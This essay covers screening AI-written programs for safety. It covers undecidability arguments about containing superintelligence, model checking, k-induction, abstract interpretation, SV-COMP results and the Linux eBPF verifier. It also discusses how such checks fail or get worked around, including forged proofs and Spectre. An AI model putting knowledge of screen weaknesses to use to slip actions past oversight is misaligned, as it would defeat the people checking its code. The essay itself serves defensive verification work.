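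He also proves that for every "faithful" verifier with limited resources, there is a sequence of unsafe systems that it keeps certifying as safe. He defines such a verifier as one that is given a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs and must accept the system if that behaviour is correct. The proof uses systems that behave well on those inputs and badly on all others. This is a fair warning about testing, because a verifier with no other evidence could be sound only by rejecting everything. Static analysis falls outside the definition because it uses the program's text, and an analyser that finds the check in version B has covered every input.

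Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain kinds of change, no algorithm can always tell whether a system that modifies itself will keep the same safety status after its next change. He wrongly infers that this holds even for systems already known to be safe. In his own example, a system is safe if it answers on every input, and each change produces a system that answers on no input except possibly 0. Every safe system therefore becomes unsafe, so a procedure that always predicts "unsafe" is always right for safe systems. His conclusion does hold for some other kinds of change. If "safe" means answering on input 0, and each change makes the system treat input 0 as it used to treat input 1, the prediction requires knowing whether the system answers on input 1, which is undecidable.

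### Particular programs and arbitrary ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues within weeks of the journal version. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work on particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence can run arbitrary programs, but CSER responds that engineers could in principle build one that doesn't. It also warns that some programs may be predictable in principle but too complex to predict in practice.

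Research on busy beavers has since given an example of CSER's distinction. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 five-state Turing machines that researchers believed, but couldn't prove, would never halt. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined which five-state machines halt, although no procedure can do the same for machines of every size.

The reply is more convincing when engineers design a system and then verify it than when a tool screens code. A screening tool has to handle whatever programs it is given, and it has seconds rather than years to analyze them. Coding agents also regularly run code they haven't seen before, such as a project's test suite, so a ban on arbitrary subroutines would rule out much of their work.

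### Programs that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose avoiding arbitrary programs. Developers would instead start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Each system would also have to reach a final state after finitely many steps. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If the input has L bits, a checker could in principle test all 2ᴸ possible inputs. It would take less computation to check each output as the network produces it and replace any that fails with a harmless one.

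A network can lose its halting guarantee when it runs in a loop, as it does in a coding agent. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, Melo and colleagues suggest ending the loop with a counter, and give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable limit. At a billion steps per second, reaching that limit would take about 38 million years. They acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system safe but say that it makes safety decidable.

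Even this is true only if the number of possible inputs is limited. Here is the Goldbach program without its loop:

```
check(n):
    if n is even, n > 2 and n is not the sum of two primes:
        delete("/home/ana/notes.tmp")
```

Suppose a program takes a number n, checks Goldbach's conjecture for every even number from 4 to n, and deletes a file if it finds a counterexample. It halts on every n, but it is safe on every n only if the conjecture is true. Similarly, for any program p, we can write a program that simulates p for n steps and deletes the file if p has halted by then. This program always halts, and it is safe on every n if and only if p never halts. Safety on all inputs therefore remains undecidable even for programs that always halt.

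Programmers can guarantee that a program halts by writing it in a restricted language. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) describes one called FOR, in which the number of times a loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts. Only version A of the clean-up script has this form. FOR programs can add, multiply and produce enormous numbers, but no FOR program can interpret every FOR program.

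Every language of this kind omits some computation that halts. Let P₀, P₁, P₂, … be its programs, and let d(n) be the result of Pₙ on input n, plus 1. Computing d(n) always halts because Pₙ does. But d differs from every Pₙ on input n, so no program in the language computes it. *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* uses this kind of argument to prove that no language captures exactly the functions whose computation halts on every input. Meyer and Ritchie (1967) observed that a language that can describe arbitrarily complex computations must also be able to describe infinite ones.

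The restricted language can compute other functions, but only with much longer programs, as Manuel Blum proved in *On the size of machines* (1967). Suppose that an interpreter for the restricted language takes 900 characters in an ordinary language. With perhaps another 100 characters, a programmer can define a function that returns the result of Pₙ on n, plus 1, if Pₙ has at most 10¹⁰⁰⁰ characters, and returns 0 otherwise. No restricted program of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ characters computes this function. A longer one can, because only finitely many inputs give anything but 0 and a table can list them, but it needs more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ characters, compared with about 1,000 for the ordinary program. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) attributes such reductions in length to the short program not having to certify its own halting, since a proof outside the program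 does that.

In practice, these limits rule out few useful programs. If a computation ends within 2⁸⁰ steps, a restricted program can carry it out by simulating the ordinary program in a loop of at most 2⁸⁰ rounds. The only extra text is the simulator and the limit. *Turing-Church thesis, constructve mathematics and intuitionist logic* (2021) quotes the computer scientist David Turner, who in 2004 thought it likely that languages in which every program halts could accommodate nearly all the programs people need. But the simulation trick also means that a halting guarantee alone does little to help screening, because a loop of 2⁸⁰ rounds may be just as hard to settle in a few seconds as one with no limit.

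### Useful programs that a sound screen flags

The pessimists are still right that a sound screen may flag programs that a useful system needs. For the policy about /work, the program's author can avoid this by adding a check before every deletion. A safe program always passes the check, so it does the same work as before, and a simple analyser can now accept it. There may be no such check for a policy such as "never harm humans" or the confidentiality policy in the previous section.

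For any safe program whose behaviour doesn't depend on the allow-list, an allow-list containing only that program would be a sound screen that accepts it. But knowing that the program belongs on the list may require a proof that nobody has found. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that work on epidemics and climate change needs programs too general to verify, but they give no example of one.

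## The view that whatever is not proved safe in time should be flagged

The standard response to undecidability in program verification is to accept a program only if the analysis has proved it safe, and to flag everything else.

The main argument for flagging whatever is not proved safe in time is that the guarantee then doesn't depend on the time budget. A screen with a one-second budget flags more safe programs than a screen with an hour, but neither accepts a harmful one. If a screen accepts programs that the analyser couldn't decide in time, an author who knows the budget can write a harmful program that takes longer to analyse. A screen should also flag a program when the analyser crashes or runs out of memory, because otherwise an author could get a harmful program accepted by making the analyser crash. The rules of SV-COMP likewise count both outcomes as UNKNOWN, just like a time-out.

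People notice a false alarm at once because the script doesn't run, but they may not notice a miss until the files are gone. The Linux kernel likewise rejects small programs that users try to load into it unless it can prove them safe within a fixed limit on the analysis.

This rule causes false alarms, so it is practical only if the analyser can prove most safe programs safe within the time limit. Verifiers have several techniques for this, and each leaves different safe programs unproved.

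### Bounded model checking

Model checking explores all the states that a system can reach. In the 1990s, many tools stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which represent logical formulas compactly. According to Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999), such tools could usually handle systems with hundreds of state variables, but for larger systems the diagrams became too large for the computers of the time. *Bounded model checking* checks only whether a violation can occur within k steps. It turns this question into a formula and passes it to a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for values of yes/no variables that make a formula true.

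For software, k usually limits the rounds of each loop. The tool *unrolls* the loop, which means that it replaces the loop with k copies of its body. In version A of the clean-up script, let m be the number of names on the list. Round i breaks the policy if it takes place and its name ends in .tmp but lies outside /work:

```
V(i) = (i <= m) and tmp(i) and not work(i)
```

To check the first k rounds, the solver looks for a list of names that satisfies this formula:

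```
(0 <= m <= 100) and (V(1) or V(2) or ... or V(k))
```

One round is enough here because the solver can choose m = 1 and the name /home/ana/notes.tmp. If the formula describes the machine correctly, any solution is an actual list on which the script breaks the policy, so a flag based on it is correct.

Now suppose the script deletes a name only if it lies in /work. V(i) then requires both work(i) and not work(i), which is impossible. The solver can prove this without trying each list, because the contradiction doesn't depend on the names.

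In *CBMC*, Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023) describe a widely used bounded model checker for C. In one example, they check a function that returns the absolute value of a 32-bit integer. CBMC's first run reported success, but only because the function contained no conditions to check. With the overflow check switched on, CBMC built a formula of 221 variables and 203 clauses. The solver took about 4 milliseconds to find an input that fails, −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart doesn't fit into 32 bits. As the first run shows, a screen's proof gives no assurance about a policy that was left out of the formula.

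"No violation up to k" is only a partial guarantee. Another of Kroening and colleagues' examples is a program that acquires and releases a lock in a loop. CBMC finds no fault when it checks one round of the loop but finds one when it checks two, because the program can release a lock it doesn't hold only after a round in which it failed to acquire the lock.

To check whether k rounds are enough, the tool can add an *unwinding assertion* after the last copy of the loop body, which states that the loop has ended by then. For version A, the solver looks for a list with m > k. If k is 3, a list of four names is a solution, so some runs go beyond the unrolled part. If k is 100, m > 100 contradicts the limit m ≤ 100, so there is no solution. The unrolled program then covers every run, and the version with the /work condition is safe on every list of up to 100 names. But if the limit is stated only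 in a comment and read_list can return 101 names, the proof rests on a false assumption.

*Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024) explains that a bounded model checker that finds no violation reports TRUE only if it has fully unrolled every loop, and otherwise reports UNKNOWN. CPAchecker can start with a loop bound of k = 0 and raise it by one until it finds a violation, completes a proof or runs out of resources. This suits a screen, which can let k rise until its time budget ends. A screen that uses CBMC can't rely on the success message alone, because without unwinding assertions that message doesn't necessarily mean the program is correct.

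*Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) describes the partial guarantee as "no false negatives relative to the bound", where a false negative is a miss. If the unwinding assertions pass, the guarantee is not limited to the bound. One of the paper's case studies is ML-KEM, an encryption method whose loops handle exactly 256 coefficients. Such fixed loops are typical of C code written with verification in mind, but a clean-up script may well have none.

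### Completeness thresholds

A *completeness threshold* is a number k such that a program with no violation in its first k steps has none at all. For version A, 100 rounds are enough. The number of possible states is a valid threshold for any program with finite memory, even one that runs forever, because the shortest run to a violation never visits the same state twice. If it did, cutting out the steps between the two visits would make it shorter.

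If version B never stops and next_name computes each name from a one-byte counter alone, 256 rounds without a violation prove the script safe, because the counter has only 256 values. With a 64-bit counter, the threshold is far more rounds than any tool can unroll. A smaller threshold may exist, but finding the smallest one is no easier than screening, because it is 0 for every safe program and above 0 for every unsafe one.

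Sometimes a tool can shorten the loop instead. *Proving Safety with Trace Automata and Bounded Model Checking* (2014) uses *acceleration*, which adds a single step with the effect of many rounds. The countdown from 9**9**9 in an earlier section subtracts 1 in each round. An accelerated version can subtract any number up to x at once, and it can reach a failing assertion if and only if the original program can. But the unwinding assertion still fails, because the tool can always take another accelerated step, even though one step can do the work of two. Adding a variable that forbids two accelerated steps in a row fixes this, so that one round covers every run. The method needs a formula for the effect of n rounds, which usually won't exist for a loop that calls an arbitrary next_name.

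When the budget ends, bounded model checking has ruled out violations only up to the last k that it finished. It cannot prove a safe program safe if the program's loops run longer than that. Version B with the /work condition is one such program, although a reader can easily see that it is safe.

### k-induction

*Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants* (2015) notes that tools such as CBMC typically fail on loops with an unknown number of rounds, and proposes a form of mathematical induction for them. Let I(s) mean that s is a possible starting state, T(s, t) that one round leads from s to t, and P(s) that the round leading to s kept the policy. (At the start, P holds because nothing has happened yet.) *k-induction* gives two formulas to a solver:

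```
Base:  I(s0) and T(s0, s1) and ... and T(s[k-2], s[k-1])
       and (not P(s0) or ... or not P(s[k-1]))

Step:  P(s0) and T(s0, s1) and P(s1) and ... and P(s[k-1])
       and T(s[k-1], s[k]) and not P(s[k])
```

If the base formula has no solution, the first k states of every run are free of violations. If the step formula has no solution, any k consecutive states without a violation are followed by another state without one. Together, these results show that runs of any length are free of violations. For version B with the /work condition, k = 1 is enough, because no round can delete a file outside /work, whatever happened before it.

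The step formula can start from any state, including states that the program never reaches. This is why the method can fail on safe programs such as this one:

```
folder = "/work"
while more_names():
    name = next_name()             # a file name without slashes
    if name ends with ".tmp":
        delete(folder + "/" + name)
```

The script is safe because folder never changes. But with k = 3, the step formula has a solution in which folder is /home/ana. The first two names end in .txt, so the script deletes nothing and P holds. The third is notes.tmp, which the script deletes, so P fails. A larger k doesn't help, because the solver can add more .txt names before it.

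The remedy is an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start of every round. Here it is folder = "/work", which is true before the loop and stays true because no round changes folder. Once the tool adds it to the step formula, folder can no longer be /home/ana, and k = 1 is enough. The 2015 method works automatically, so users don't have to write such invariants.

If the budget ends before the step formula succeeds, only the base formula's result remains, and it gives no stronger guarantee than bounded model checking. The safe programs that remain unproved mostly need an invariant the tool hasn't found. The program's author may know the invariant and could supply it.

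### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced *abstract interpretation* in 1977. It is one of the main ways to find invariants and can also prove programs safe on its own. The analyser replaces exact values with descriptions that include every possible value and may include extra ones. An interval such as [0, 100] can describe a number, and a prefix can describe a file path. Where two branches of a program meet, the analyser merges their descriptions. If x is 1 on one branch and 4 on the other, the result is [1, 4], which also includes 2 and 3.

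In the script with the folder variable, every path that reaches the delete instruction starts with /work/. The analyser can establish this after a pass or two through the loop, and the result holds for any number of names. If another branch set folder to /home/ana, the merged prefix would be "/", and the screen would have to flag the script. The comment about slashes also matters, because a path such as /work/../home/ana/notes.tmp starts with /work/ but leads outside it.

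Descriptions that cover too much cause false alarms. Suppose that the policy allows at most 100 deletions, and the script is:

```
left = 100
deleted = 0
while left > 0:
    delete(next_work_file())
    left = left - 1
    deleted = deleted + 1
```

It makes exactly 100 deletions, so it is safe. An analyser that uses intervals finds these values at the top of the loop:

| Passes through the loop | left | deleted |
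|---|---|---|
| 0 | [100, 100] | [0, 0] |
| 1 | [99, 100] | [0, 1] |
| 2 | [98, 100] | [0, 2] |
| 100 | [0, 100] | [0, 100] |

The real loop ends here, but the analysis continues because the intervals describe each variable separately, which allows `left` to be 100 while `deleted` is also 100. Another round then seems possible, which raises `deleted` to 101, then 102, and so on forever.

*Widening* forces the analysis to stop. If a bound keeps moving from one pass to the next, the analyser replaces it with infinity. After two passes, the interval for `left` might be (−∞, 100] and the interval for `deleted` might be [0, ∞). One more pass can repair the interval for `left`, because the loop runs only while `left` is at least 1, so `left` never falls below 0. Nothing in the loop limits `deleted`, so its interval stays [0, ∞). The screen flags a safe script because that interval includes 101.

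A more detailed analysis would also track sums of variables. It would find that `left + deleted` is always 100 and, since `left` is at least 0, that `deleted` is at most 100. This takes more time and memory. Developers can remove many kinds of false alarm by making the analysis more detailed, but by the earlier theorem they can't remove all of them.

Widening guarantees that the analysis ends, but not that it ends within the budget. An unfinished analysis proves nothing, because its intermediate results can be wrong. After two passes, for example, the table gives 2 as the upper bound on `deleted`, which is false. A developer who needs answers sooner can make the analyser widen earlier or use coarser descriptions, but either change causes more false alarms.

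Tools also combine the techniques. As Kroening and colleagues explain, CBMC first uses a rough analysis of this kind to mark where a fault might occur. The solver then determines which suspected faults are real.

### Symbolic execution

*Symbolic execution* runs a program on symbols that stand for unknown inputs. When a condition could go either way, the tool splits the run into two paths and records what the input must satisfy to follow each. At a delete instruction, a solver looks for an input that follows the path and breaks the policy. If it finds one, that input is an actual example of a violation. If none exists, that part of the path is safe for every input that follows it, whereas a single test run checks only one input.

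The number of paths can grow exponentially, a problem known as *path explosion*. In version A with the /work condition, the script either deletes or skips each name, so a list of m names has 2ᵐ paths. Lists of up to 100 names have about 2.5 × 10³⁰ paths in total, and exploring them at a million paths per second would take about 8 × 10¹⁶ years. Bounded model checking could settle the same script with k = 100 because it puts all the paths into a single formula.

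If the tool takes the shortest lists first, a billion paths cover every list of up to 28 names and part of those with 29. None of these paths reaches a 40th name, so a script could treat that name differently and delete it wherever it is without any explored path showing this. A time-out therefore doesn't settle whether the program is safe, however many paths the tool has finished. Flagging every time-out most affects safe programs with many conditions inside loops, even if every branch is harmless.

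### What verifiers can settle in 15 minutes

SV-COMP provides the best available evidence of how these techniques perform together. In both 2025 and 2026, each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. The scoring penalizes wrong answers so heavily that developers have good reason to let their tools report UNKNOWN when the analysis is inconclusive.

Beyer and Strejček report these results for the three highest-ranked tools on all 36,402 C tasks. Under the contest rules, tools must support most answers with evidence that a second tool confirms. The share of unsettled tasks is the remainder after subtracting all the other columns.

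| Tool | Correct and confirmed | Correct, not confirmed | Unsettled | Wrong claim of a violation | Wrong proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 16,550 (45.5%) | 736 (2.0%) | 52.5% | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 (59.4%) | 930 (2.6%) | 38.0% | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 (44.4%) | 347 (1.0%) | 54.6% | 2 | 3 |

UAutomizer won although CPAchecker solved more tasks, because the overall score gives small categories of tasks as much weight as large ones.

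The contest counts a false alarm only if a tool claims a violation that doesn't exist. A screen that flags by default also raises one for every safe program that the tool leaves unsettled, which is a far larger number. According to SV-COMP (2026), 24,567 of the C programs have the property in question and 11,835 violate it. (About 7% of the tasks ask whether a program always finishes, which isn't a safety property.) If a screen ran one of these tools for 15 minutes and accepted only what the tool proved, the results would be as follows:

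| Tool | Safe programs accepted | Safe programs flagged | Harmful programs accepted | Average processor time per confirmed proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPAchecker | 14,440 (59%) | 41% | 0 | 35 seconds |
| UAutomizer | 11,853 (48%) | 52% | 3 | 62 seconds |
| Goblint | 10,716 (44%) | 56% | 0 | 8 seconds |
| Mopsa | 9,792 (40%) | 60% | 0 | 10 seconds |
| Symbiotic | 9,075 (37%) | 63% | 3 | 49 seconds |

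These figures support both sides. Misses are very rare. UAutomizer and Symbiotic each accepted 3 of 11,835 harmful programs, and the other three tools accepted none. But even the best of these screens would flag two in five safe programs. Few people would put up with that in a coding agent, since most of its scripts are presumably harmless.

The results also reflect the tools' techniques. Goblint and Mopsa, which rely on abstract interpretation, need far less time per proof than the others. Symbiotic, which uses symbolic execution among other methods, proved the fewest programs safe in this table but ranked first for finding violations.

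The results depend heavily on the choice of programs. One category, Hardness, supplies 6,789 of the safe programs. CPAchecker proved at least 4,314 of them safe, while Goblint proved 13. ESBMC-kind, which uses k-induction, scored 8,718 points in this category, and CBMC scored 346. That difference fits the limits of plain loop unrolling, but it may have other causes, because different teams build the two tools and nobody from CBMC's team supported it in the contest.

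The miss rates would probably be higher on new programs. Before the final evaluation, the organisers repeatedly run each tool on the public tasks, and its developers can correct any mistakes that turn up. Some results are already worse. A newcomer called iekke produced 22 wrong proofs in the concurrency category, where 604 programs are faulty. JBMC, the highest-ranked tool for Java, wrongly proved 13 of 719 faulty programs correct, or 1.8%. A tool based on a sound method can still miss violations because of a bug in its code or an error in its model of the language.

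### Contest programs and model-written scripts

The 2026 contest covered C, Java and a new format for verification tasks, but not Python or shell scripts. Most of its C tasks concern memory errors, numeric overflow and calls to a function that the program should never reach. Python prevents most memory errors, and its integers don't overflow. To check a policy about files, an analyser needs a model of what each library call does to the disk, and a script may also start other programs or assemble a command from pieces of text. None of the scores above measures how well a tool handles these problems.

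Model-written scripts do have the advantage of being short. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the contest's 2025 termination tasks, which range from artificial examples to real code. They found a median task length of about 6,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), while the clean-up script has fewer than 100. The script has less code of its own to analyse, but the libraries it calls may be much longer than any program in the contest.

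Results on real software are often much worse than on test programs. For memory safety, CPAchecker scored all 4,709 available points on Juliet, a collection of short artificial programs, but 6 of 231 on coreutils, the package that contains everyday commands such as rm and cp. The best tool on coreutils, Mopsa, scored 26. Real code isn't always this hard. Mopsa scored 3,456 of 4,440 points on one large set of tasks from Linux device drivers.

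Screening also has to be faster than the contest, because a user won't wait 15 minutes for a ten-line script. Goblint's average of 8 seconds is close to an acceptable delay for a coding agent, but it covers only the successful proofs. A screen would also use its full time limit on many of the other programs. The contest is harder than screening in one respect, because its tools must take each program as it is, whereas a coding agent can have the model add a check before every deletion.

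## The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier as a working case

For more than ten years, Linux has run a screen that by default flags any program it cannot clear within a budget. The screen protects the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single bug can crash the machine. Network and security tools need to run their own code there, for example to inspect every packet as it arrives. They use eBPF, a simple instruction set for such programs. A developer writes the program in C or Rust, a compiler translates it into eBPF instructions, and a part of the kernel called the *verifier* must accept it before it can run.

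*Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the verifier's policy. A program may use only memory that the kernel has made available to it, and must treat the data there as the right type. It must release any lock or other resource it acquires, use only a small amount of stack memory, and finish. The policy protects the kernel from crashes and hangs but does not protect the user from unwanted behaviour, so a program that discards every incoming packet can satisfy it.

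Screening eBPF programs is easier than screening Python scripts because an eBPF program can obtain kernel resources only through about 200 *helper functions*. For most of these functions, the verifier needs to check only what kinds of values the program passes.

### How the verifier explores a program

The verifier simulates the program one instruction at a time, using descriptions of possible values in place of actual inputs. When a branch could go either way, it follows both outcomes. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier tracks each register, which holds one 64-bit value, by recording whether the value is a number or a pointer, the lowest and highest values it can have, and which of its bits are certain. This is abstract interpretation, applied to each path separately.

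Suppose a program reads one byte of a packet into a register. The verifier records a range of 0 to 255 and notes that the upper 56 bits are 0. If the program multiplies the value by 14, the range becomes 0 to 3,570, and the last bit is 0 because 14 is even. Comparisons narrow the range. After the test "greater than 8", the lowest value is 9 on the branch where the test is true, and the highest is 8 on the other.

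The verifier uses these records to check each memory access. For example, before a program reads bytes 12 and 13 of a packet, it must test whether the packet has at least 14 bytes. On the branch where the test passes, the verifier marks the first 14 bytes as readable and accepts the read. Without the test, the verifier rejects the program, even if every packet it would receive is far longer. The author makes safety easy to prove by adding a check, as with the /work condition in the clean-up script.

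To limit path explosion, the verifier saves some of the states it reaches. If it returns to an instruction in a state that an accepted one covers, it stops following that path, a technique called *pruning*. For example, once it has accepted the rest of a program for values from 0 to 255, it doesn't need to check it again for values from 0 to 100. When comparing states, it ignores registers that the rest of the program never reads. *State Pruning* (2025), a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, gives the example of a six-instruction program with one branch. Without pruning, the verifier simulates nine instructions because it goes through the last three twice.

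The kernel has supported loops with a bounded number of iterations since version 5.3 in 2019 (*state pruning timeline*, 2026), and the verifier goes through them one iteration at a time. The documentation still describes a first pass that forbids loops.

The verifier's budget is 1 million instructions, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*. An instruction counts again each time the verifier simulates it, and the verifier rejects any program it can't finish exploring within the budget. It also limits successive branches, nested function calls and saved states. A program may use 512 bytes of stack memory, and one from an unprivileged user may have at most 4,096 instructions. According to the Q&A, the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try to load it. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) notes that most programs never reach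 the 1 million cap, but that the developers of Cilium, a large networking project, regularly adjust their code to satisfy the verifier.

### Two safe programs that the verifier rejects

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example in which the verifier loses a relation between two registers. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
used = get_stack(buffer, 800)           # returns 0 to 800, or an error
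if used < 0: return
get_stack(buffer + used, 800 - used)    # buffer has 800 bytes
```

The function `get_stack` writes a list of the function calls in progress, up to a given number of bytes, and returns the number of bytes it wrote. The program stores two such lists one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. The second starts at byte `used` and has at most 800 − `used` bytes, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest. But the verifier records the start and the length separately, each with a range of 0 to 800, so it calculates that the list could end as late as byte 1,600 and rejects the program. The interval analysis of `left` and `deleted` in the previous section failed for the same reason. A developer could get this program accepted by doubling the buffer to 1,600 bytes, but at least half of it would stay empty.

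Hao Sun, who develops an extension of the verifier, describes a related case from the networking project Calico in a 2025 message to the kernel mailing list. The program sets a pointer to an invalid value unless a number n is 6, and later uses the pointer only if n is 6, so it is safe. But no range can express "0 to 255 except 6", so the verifier also follows an impossible path, on which n isn't 6 at the first test but is 6 at the second, and finds an invalid memory access there. Sun notes that the verifier could avoid this by following more cases separately, but exploring the extra states would use up more of its budget.

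The next program fails only because of the budget. It assumes an earlier test that the packet has at least 20 bytes:

```
index = 0
for k = 0 to 19:
    if packet[k] == 's':
        index = index + 2**k
table[index] = 1                        # table has 2**20 entries
```

The index is always between 0 and 1,048,575, so the last line always stays inside the table. A real run takes only about a hundred instructions. But the 20 tests create 1,048,576 paths, each with a different index. Pruning doesn't help, because no saved state covers a different index, and the verifier can't ignore the index because the last line uses it. The verifier therefore passes 1 million instructions before it finishes exploring the paths. If the program tested 15 bytes instead of 20, there would be 32,768 paths, which fit within the budget.

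BMC, a program that answers requests to the data store Memcached from inside the kernel, searches each packet in a loop. It checks the packet's bounds correctly, but Jia and colleagues report that the loop contained too many branches for the verifier, so the developers limited the size of the data BMC can handle.

### How developers get safe programs accepted

Jia and colleagues searched the histories of three large projects, Cilium, Aya and Katran, for changes that developers made because of the verifier. They found 72 and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case. In 27 cases the developers split a program into smaller ones or simplified it to stay within the verifier's limits. In 22 they got the compiler to generate instructions that the verifier could analyze, and in 15 they rearranged the code so that the verifier could keep tracking a value. Most of the other changes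 worked around bugs in the verifier.

Changes made to satisfy the verifier can make a program worse. BMC needs only two programs in principle, but its developers split it into seven to stay within the verifier's limits, which have since risen. The seven programs have to pass information to each other through shared storage. In Cilium, the compiler copied a pointer with a 32-bit instruction, so the verifier treated the copy as an ordinary number and rejected the next memory access. The developers replaced that line of C with hand-written assembly. Many eBPF programs pass the verifier at only one of the compiler's optimisation levels.

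The verifier rejects both faulty and correct programs. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, collected 936 reports from developers' forums, project histories and the kernel's own tests, and reproduced 235 rejections. The program had a fault in 191 of these. The other 44 programs (19%) had correct source code, and the fix was needed in the compiler for 18, the system's configuration for 14 and the verifier itself for 12.

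Neither collection can be used to calculate the verifier's false-alarm rate, because both contain only programs that had caused trouble. They leave out programs that the verifier accepted at the first attempt and programs that developers never tried to write because they expected a rejection.

### Proofs from outside the kernel

An analysis that also recorded bounds on the sum of two registers would accept the program with the 800-byte buffer. Researchers have long worked on such analyses for eBPF. PREVAIL, which Gershuni, Amit and colleagues presented in 2019, runs outside the kernel and tracks differences between pairs of registers. Cai and colleagues consider such methods impractical inside the kernel because they are slow and would add a lot of trusted code. Kernel developers have instead improved the verifier piece by piece. For example, they adopted a more precise rule for multiplication,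 which researchers presented at the SPLASH programming conference in 2025.

*Prove It to the Kernel*, a research paper of 2025, proposes leaving the difficult reasoning to a solver outside the kernel. Sun submitted a version of the design to the kernel's developers in November 2025 as a set of patches, *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. It changes what happens when the verifier can't show that an operation is safe:

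1. The verifier works back through the current path to find the instructions that affected the operation.
2. It writes down exactly what those instructions compute, without rounding anything to a range.
3. It sends a program outside the kernel a formula that describes a violation on this path.
4. A solver there proves that no values satisfy the formula.
5. The kernel checks the proof and continues with the more precise information.

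For the 800-byte buffer, the formula requires that `used` lie between 0 and 800 and that `used` + (800 − `used`) be greater than 800. Cai and colleagues show the proof, which has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Most steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The essential one cancels `used`, which leaves 800 > 800. The kernel doesn't have to trust the solver, which may contain more than 500,000 lines of code, because a checker of about 5,000 lines tests every step.

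Sun tested the system on 512 programs that the verifier had wrongly rejected, and the system accepted 403 (79%). The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB, and the kernel needed at most about 3 seconds to check one. That is fast enough for a program that an administrator loads once, but it may be too slow for a coding agent that has to check scripts all day.

The 79% may not carry over to other programs. Sun's team had found the rejected programs by compiling the same source code with different settings. This produced 1,588 files, and Sun later said that 512 remained after he removed duplicates. Alexei Starovoitov, a kernel eBPF maintainer, looked through many of the files and found a lot of similar failures. Sun agreed and said this was because of how the team had found the programs.

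### Replacing the verifier with a safe language

Jia and colleagues' system, Rex, removes the verifier. Developers write programs in safe Rust, the part of Rust in which the compiler rules out invalid memory accesses. While a program runs, Rex checks whatever the compiler couldn't settle in advance. In the table example, it would compare the index with the table's size just before the access, so the number of paths wouldn't matter. If a check fails or the program exceeds a time limit, Rex stops the program, releases its locks and removes it from the kernel.

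The run-time checks add little overhead. The Rex rewrite of BMC handled 1.98 million requests per second on eight processor cores, compared with 1.92 million for the eBPF version. It also took 326 lines of Rust, compared with 513 lines of C in seven programs. Operations that Rex has to keep a record of can be noticeably slower. For example, acquiring and releasing a lock took 183 nanoseconds instead of 130.

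In exchange, some faults are detected only after the program has started. Rex then removes the faulty program and any others that share stored data with it, since that data may be inconsistent. The timer can't interrupt programs that run in certain hardware interrupts. Rex's safety also depends on the Rust compiler, which Jia and colleagues acknowledge is larger than the eBPF verifier. The compiler rejects some safe programs, as any sound screen must. But Rust programmers already write with the compiler's rules in mind, while the verifier's rules are mostly undocumented and apply to instructions the programmer never sees.

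### Errors in the verifier

The verifier's designers intend it to have no misses, but a mistake in a single rule can cause one. If the rule for an arithmetic instruction gives too narrow a range, the verifier may accept a program that writes outside its memory. Jia and colleagues point out that people constantly report vulnerabilities in the verifier, and see this as a sign that a bug-free verifier is hard to achieve in practice.

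Researchers have therefore begun to verify the verifier. Zheng and colleagues cite several studies that check the rules for value ranges and known bits. One of the tools, Agni, automatically compares these rules with what the instructions do, and a few kernel developers have used it on new changes. It has found rules that were wrong in isolation but harmless in practice, because a step they all share cleans up their inputs first. Around kernel version 6.3, developers changed that step in ways that made Agni's check very slow. The verifier changes constantly, so a proof about one version may not hold for the next.

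Accepting proofs from outside adds another possible source of errors, the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker in Sun's patches. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, some proof steps weren't checked, and some code accessed memory incorrectly. An attacker could have used a forged proof to get an unsafe program accepted. Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved it correct with the proof assistant Lean. On 1,891 separate proofs, Keel accepted everything the old checker had accepted, plus 16 valid proofs it had rejected. Inside the kernel, Keel was 1.3 times as fast. The guarantee still depends on the verifier sending the right formula, because a valid proof of the wrong formula doesn't show that the program is safe.

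A screen can also fail because its model of the machine is wrong. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that exploit the way processors begin executing instructions before determining whether the program will reach them. A read guarded by a correct bounds test may therefore run briefly even when the test fails, and leave traces that reveal secret data. The kernel's developers responded by rejecting programs that might be vulnerable to such attacks. *VeriFence* (2024) found that these defences reject between 31% and 54% of 844 real programs from popular projects, and that users turn them off to keep their programs working. Its more precise defences reduced the rejections to zero.

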